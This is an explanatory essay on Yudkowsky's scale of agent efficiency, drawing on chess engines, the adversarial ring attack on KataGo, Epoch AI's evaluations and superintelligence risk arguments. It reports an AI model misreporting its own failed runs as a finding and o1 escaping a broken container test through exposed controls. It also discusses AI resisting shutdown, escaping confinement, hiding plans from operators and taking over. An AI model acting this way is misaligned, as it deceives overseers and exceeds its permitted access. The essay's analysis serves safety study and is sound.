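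Players who think humans still matter mostly cite individual cases. A contributor to the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (NNUE is a type of neural network that chess engines use to evaluate positions) points to a correspondence game that grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran won with moves the engines had not selected. In another thread, *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?*, Peter Berger writes that opening lines that give engines trouble have become rare but still exist. He adds that people usually spot them with the help of another engine or high-level human analysis, so other engines may deserve some of the credit.

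In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a US Chess forum discussion, Alex Relyea argues that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while a human can improve a lot. That would explain why human help might still improve an engine's play in correspondence chess after it had stopped doing so in faster games. But Relyea also recalls a tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game, so the extra hours seldom produce a win.

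Chess engines are probably very close to efficient relative to everyone, but a few exceptions in the openings are enough to support the stricter page. Someone who assumed that every strange engine move was good would almost always be right, but would occasionally overlook a mistake.

### The trick that beats superhuman Go programs

Go provides much clearer evidence that the two tests can give different results. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo, and let it consult KataGo's neural network to anticipate the replies. The adversary learned only to beat KataGo, and amateurs can beat the adversary.

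The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games this way, but only when KataGo played without searching ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo's network wrongly evaluates such rings. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and KataGo plays much better than the best humans at that setting.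 At ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

People can use this trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

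KataGo was strongly superhuman in ordinary games, but it had an error that people could predict, so it was not efficient. A human adviser would still have added almost nothing in those games, because the dangerous rings hardly ever arise in them. Against the adversary, the same adviser could have turned nearly certain defeat into an easy win by warning KataGo to protect its ring. The result of the advice test therefore depends on the opponent. Applying the Deep Blue inference here would also have been a mistake, because a spectator who trusted KataGo would have assumed that it had a good reason to leave the ring alone.

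KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals studied with it for three years apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. During that time people couldn't have predicted the error, so KataGo may have looked efficient relative to nearly all of them. It lost that status when somebody published the trick, although the program had not changed. Whether an agent is efficient therefore depends on the date as well as the group of people it is compared with, and a long record without a known exploit is weaker evidence of efficiency than it seems.

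Defenses have helped only in part. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each one:

| Defense | New adversary's win rate | Positions KataGo-style program examined per move |
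|---|---:|---:|
| Ring positions in KataGo's training, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, with more such training, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All four adversaries used variations of the ring. Humans see little difference between these variations and can defend against any of them, but the programs did not generalize from the rings they had trained on. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that makes the December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. An adversary using this trick won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but the trick worked less well against deeper search.

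The defenses did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round defense in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining two designs significantly reduced the success of the ring attack. But that test used an existing adversary, and earlier defenses also did well until somebody trained a new one. KataGo has changed since May 2024 and now supports transformers, so these win rates may not apply to the current version.

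A human can beat a Go program even if it lacks this kind of weakness. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, as 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 or 18 points, and won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, according to 羊城晚报, he used a long, known opening sequence to reduce the space in which KataGo could catch up. Even a perfect player can lose from far enough behind, so the match is evidence of how much stronger KataGo is than humans, but it is little evidence of whether KataGo's moves contained predictable errors.

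### General models at office work

People can find errors in general-purpose models without training an adversary. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives models tasks from its own work and grades their work by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top scorers on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

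In the October round, the staff could see problems that the models could not. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

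Efficiency rules out only errors that people can predict, and noticing a mistake afterward is easier than predicting it. But some of the faults in the November round were habits that a manager could plan for. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also had better work by humans in front of them and still ranked it below their own, which is a particular problem for the argument that a sufficiently capable agent will use any good idea a human could have.

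Instrumental efficiency is judged by the agent's own preferences, which makes these results harder to interpret than a chess game. A chess program's goal is to win, but nobody can be sure that a language model's goal is to satisfy Epoch's graders. If it had another goal, such as producing work that looks finished, some of its apparent mistakes might serve that goal well. The wasted runs look more like incompetence, since it is hard to think of a goal they would have served.

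Epoch's standard is also lower than efficiency. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An acceptable chart may still have faults that a good designer could predict and fix.

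## How the scale is used in arguments about superintelligence

Yudkowsky made the scale to work out when particular safety problems begin. Operators can easily supervise a machine if they could have thought of all its moves themselves, and at each higher level they lose some reason for confidence. Arbital matches the levels to problems roughly as follows:

| Level | What the operators should expect |
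|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | No surprising tactics |
| Infrahuman | Surprising tactics, but no surprisingly good results |
| Par-human | The AI may win contests against humans, or get past safeguards that take about human ability to break |
| High-human | The AI will probably notice the strategies that humans notice |
| Superhuman | Strategies humans can't foresee, and some successes at things no human can do |
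| Efficient | The AI will notice every opportunity that humans notice |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI may act faster than humans can react, or win from a much worse starting position |
| Optimal | No particular new problem |

Yudkowsky cautions, in discussing the par-human level, that if safety depends on people winning a contest against their own AI, they have probably already made a mistake by building something that works against them. The scale includes optimal play because only a known limit on performance can rule out a strongly superhuman AI. People know the limit for tic-tac-toe, but not for persuasion or engineering.

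### Strategies that humans cannot foresee

Arbital calls the problem at the superhuman level "cognitive uncontainability". An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't sharply predict what it can and can't do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

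In the strong form of the problem, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognize its plan as good even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they wouldn't see how a sketched air conditioner could cool it, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. They would also have no basis for saying how cool a house could get.

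Superhuman ability in a rich domain makes an agent uncontainable, but Yudkowsky notes that a less competent agent can be uncontainable too, if it searches among possibilities that people handle badly. His *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) describes an example. OpenAI had asked its model o1 to break into a program running in a container, a sealed-off software environment, but a fault in the test stopped the container from starting. The model scanned the network and found that somebody had left the container controls open by mistake. It then started a new copy of the container with a command that printed the secret text it was supposed to steal. o1 was a much weaker hacker than a professional, so surprising tactics came well before superhuman results, as the table suggests.

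A further problem is that a strongly superhuman AI might win even if it starts far behind. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might talk its way out of confinement, take over the stock market in a month starting from $1,000, or defeat the world's armies with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. The analogy is to a superhuman Go player who might beat the best human despite giving him two stones. But Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with that handicap and extra time, so a modest head start can be enough to beat even a strongly superhuman opponent. Go players can measure the value of a head start, but nobody has a similar measure for a protein synthesizer against an army.

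### What efficiency adds

If an AI is assumed to be efficient, people don't need to ask how clever it must be to notice a particular strategy. For example, staying switched on helps with almost any goal, because an agent that is off can do little to achieve it. Humans can see this, and an efficient agent sees every useful strategy that humans see, so it will see this one. By the same reasoning, it will anticipate any trap its operators have thought of.

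Arbital presents efficiency as sufficient for these conclusions and explicitly says it is not necessary. To see the point of avoiding shutdown, an AI needs only a rough picture of its situation, including that it runs on hardware people can turn off, and an ability to plan across domains. A fairly mediocre planner could have both. An AI that sees the point might still not act on it, since its goals might favor letting people turn it off.

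### Would a superintelligence keep humans around?

Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* argues against the common suggestion that an AI with alien goals would keep humans because they are useful to it. When someone thinks of a nice policy that produces some paperclips, there will generally be a nasty one that produces more. For example, the AI could keep humans because their varied life experience might lead to good suggestions, but it would get more useful observations by taking their brains apart, archiving the information, and simulating far more kinds of agents in far more kinds of situations. Since we can see this, an efficient paperclip maximizer would see it too.

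Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, still make this argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more so. Even if its notion of symmetry favored humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. Being the most efficient solution may not protect humans either, since people have no better way of getting eggs than keeping chickens, and the chickens have fared badly. They apply the same argument to xAI's hope that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would want humans around.

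The argument assumes that great ability makes an AI efficient, that the AI pursues a stable goal, and that we can tell which plan serves that goal better.

#### Ability and efficiency

KataGo's weakness with rings is the best counterexample to the assumption that ability brings efficiency. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a small advantage in skill isn't enough. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another part of the supplement, they use the term "relative efficiency" and point out that a moderately better chess player will still make blunders that you correctly recognize. The gap has to be so large that when your opponent's move looks bad, you doubt your own analysis.

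But the argument about keeping humans assumes only that the AI won't miss a plan that, as Arbital puts it, seems obvious to a human after five minutes' thought, not that it is efficient at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares ran a rough test of this in December 2024 by asking GPT-4o about the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. GPT-4o produced a long list of better methods, including an engineered virus. It may have got them from the internet, but a superintelligence could read that too.

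That is a good reply, though GPT-4o had the advantage of being asked to look for a better plan. KataGo never searched in the right place, and the models that Epoch AI tested undervalued better human work. It still seems unlikely that a superintelligence would overlook an idea this simple when so much of its goals was at stake.

#### A stable goal

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether a superintelligent system has to be an agent with a goal. He observes that researchers took this picture from an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposes instead a comprehensive set of AI services that together might do everything a superintelligence could. If no single agent is pursuing a goal, such as making paperclips, it makes little sense to ask which plan would serve that goal better.

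*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, objects that language models are "prediction without steering" and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans use traditional software that people can interpret.

The supplement's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* answers that good prediction requires steering. Someone trying to predict the physical world has to design experiments and adjust them along the way, for example when the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which roughly implies that an agent that prefers some outcomes to others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. They concede that no finite mind meets this standard perfectly.

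The theorem gives little support to the idea of a *stable* goal. The example of waste given with it is Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, fails, decides they are sour, and might later refuse to buy them at a low price. No "simple, time-independent" utility function is said to describe him, but a complicated one that changes over time still could. An AI with a utility function like that could be no easier to predict than the fox.

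o1's behavior is a better answer to Reason, because the model itself worked out how to get around the broken container. Yudkowsky traces its persistence to its training, in which OpenAI reinforced chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. This taught the model to notice errors and try another route. He expects companies to keep making models more persistent because persistent models solve harder problems and earn more money.

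This answers Drexler less well, since a service can work persistently at one task and then stop. Yudkowsky replies that a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited behavior, because even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor if that were the easiest way to get a good enough result. But he doesn't show how often a lazy AI would do this.

#### Judging which plan is better

Economists' usual argument for trade is Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with hot dogs. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

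| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Both countries save time, although Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

The law of comparative advantage assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. Suppose Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land and use it to support 45 hours of Freedonian labor. It would gain 45 hours, minus the hours spent on the conquest, whereas trade saves it one hour. Yudkowsky's real-world example is horses. Many were sent to glue factories after cars arrived, because their work no longer paid for their hay. *on comparative advantage and agi* similarly argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but the pay for that task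 may not be enough to live on.

How much trade protects people depends on how well they can already protect themselves. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* considers a person who makes a hundred cat videos a day with resources that an AI could use to make vastly more. The AI would try to seize the resources even if it had only one chance in fifty thousand of succeeding, unless a failed attempt would leave it worse off. If the person has reliable guarantees against seizure, the AI will trade.

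Humans also have some practical protection because an AI would need them to run the power stations and factories. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid robot that can do what a human does to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Until then, killing everybody would leave an AI less able to make paperclips. An efficient AI would recognize this, but once it could replace people it would have no reason to keep them, and it would have some reason to hide that from them beforehand.

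Arbital expects a strongly superhuman AI to shorten the wait, perhaps by predicting how proteins fold, then learning to design them, and eventually building molecular nanotechnology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and protein design has advanced a great deal since, but neither has led to molecular nanotechnology. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the remaining engineering problems. Arbital's AI would have to solve those too, so the evidence doesn't refute Arbital's claim.

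Showing that an efficient AI would reject one plan that is good for people also doesn't show that it would choose a plan that is bad for them. If we can see that simulating people works better than keeping them for their suggestions, an efficient AI won't keep them *for their suggestions*. But it may do something nobody has thought of, as cognitive uncontainability gives us good reason to expect, and we can't inspect that plan to see whether it includes humans. Yudkowsky and Soares judge it very unlikely that happy, healthy, free people would be the best means to some unrelated end, because they are such a specific arrangement of matter. It would be hard to name an unrelated end that they would serve best.

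The AI might also spare people because doing so would take so little of its resources, and Yudkowsky's 2024 essay is mainly a reply to this hope. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. The AI wouldn't need to be hostile to kill people. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the biosphere would freeze if something else used up the sunlight.

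The small number can also support the opposite conclusion. An AI that cared enough about humans to give them a billionth of the Sun's energy would be giving them about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could easily spend the $77 if he wanted to. His argument applies to an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and we can't infer from an AI's efficiency whether a real one would care a little.

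### Corporations as superintelligences

Some people call corporations superintelligences, often to suggest that they are the real threat, or that a machine superintelligence would be no worse. Arbital replies that a superintelligence would be efficient, and corporations plainly aren't. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that traders had recognized for years. The share price may be efficient, but traders couldn't make money by correcting the company's mistake, so the mistake lasted. Activist investors sometimes buy a large stake and force a change, but this is slow and expensive.

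Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* attributes the difference to how well a task can be divided among many people. In 2010, a corporation the size of Microsoft wouldn't have played Go much better than its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet. Aircraft design is much easier to divide, so Boeing's best airliner is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone.

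Boeing is strongly superhuman at designing airliners compared with a single engineer, but it isn't efficient if that engineer can correctly identify a bad decision. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. Hiring more people also doesn't make anyone think faster.

These cases are suggestive but not very strong evidence. The Go match is a thought experiment, and it works only if set before modern Go programs, since a company with one could beat any human without employing a good player. Kasparov's win was one game, and it tests voting, which is not how most companies make decisions. Better evidence is that very few companies have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Arbital suspects that companies avoid them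 because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. An efficient company would not reject useful information for that reason.

*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* similarly argues that whole markets are superintelligent, because people produce far more goods and services with markets than without them. This shows that markets beat unorganized humans at production, but Yudkowsky's definition requires superiority in every cognitive domain, and a market can't design a reactor. Even if markets did count as superintelligent, their being harmless wouldn't show that a much more powerful superintelligence would be harmless.

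### Does the safety problem depend on efficiency?

One commenter on Arbital's efficiency page had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on epistemic efficiency, which they took to mean roughly "smarter in every way". They thought that neither the safety problem nor an AI's economic value changes in kind when the AI goes from being smarter than people in some ways to being smarter in every way, though the shift does change how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. In their view, superintelligence in this sense would be enough to produce many interesting phenomena, but almost none of them require it. They also found corporations a better starting point than individual humans for thinking about AI, and expected many methods for aligning AI to work on organizations.

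The reply on the same page defends efficiency as a property we should expect from enough raw cognitive power, with market prices and games as understandable precedents. The reply also uses efficiency to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations, and as a short answer to anyone who expects a very capable AI to follow a plan that humans can improve. It concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". Both the shutdown example and the argument about keeping humans assume more than they need, since the AI has to notice only one fairly obvious thing in each.

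The reply then goes too far by dismissing any AI that isn't efficient in some domain, on the grounds that such an AI couldn't even play superhuman chess. Arbital's own page says superhuman chess programs are not efficient, except relative to weaker players.

A commenter on *Advanced agent properties* raises a different problem, saying that Yudkowsky often describes safety as hard because an AI is *not yet* efficient, especially at predicting human behavior. The commenter's example is Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can trust a smarter successor whose exact decisions it can't predict. They accuse him of switching between extremely powerful agents and ones that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, and they want control methods that work across the whole range.

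The table of levels supports this commenter. An AI can surprise people with its tactics, beat them in contests, and use strategies that nobody foresees before it becomes efficient. An inefficient AI may also cause harm that an efficient one would avoid, for example by misjudging how people will react to its actions. The first commenter even thought that assuming an AI was smarter in every way made the safety problem easier.

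Critics of the 2025 book have mostly argued about other things. Lawfare calls its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but concludes that they leave two important premises implicit and prove a fair bit less than they state. Efficiency doesn't settle any of Lawfare's questions. For example, an AI might see every plan that humans can see and still lack the means to defeat humanity.

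Yudkowsky and Soares think the idea belongs in computer science or possibly economics textbooks. They use it mainly to argue against people who hope to outsmart a superintelligence with a trick that even a human adversary would anticipate. This argument only requires the AI to be as alert as a competent human opponent, not efficient at everything.
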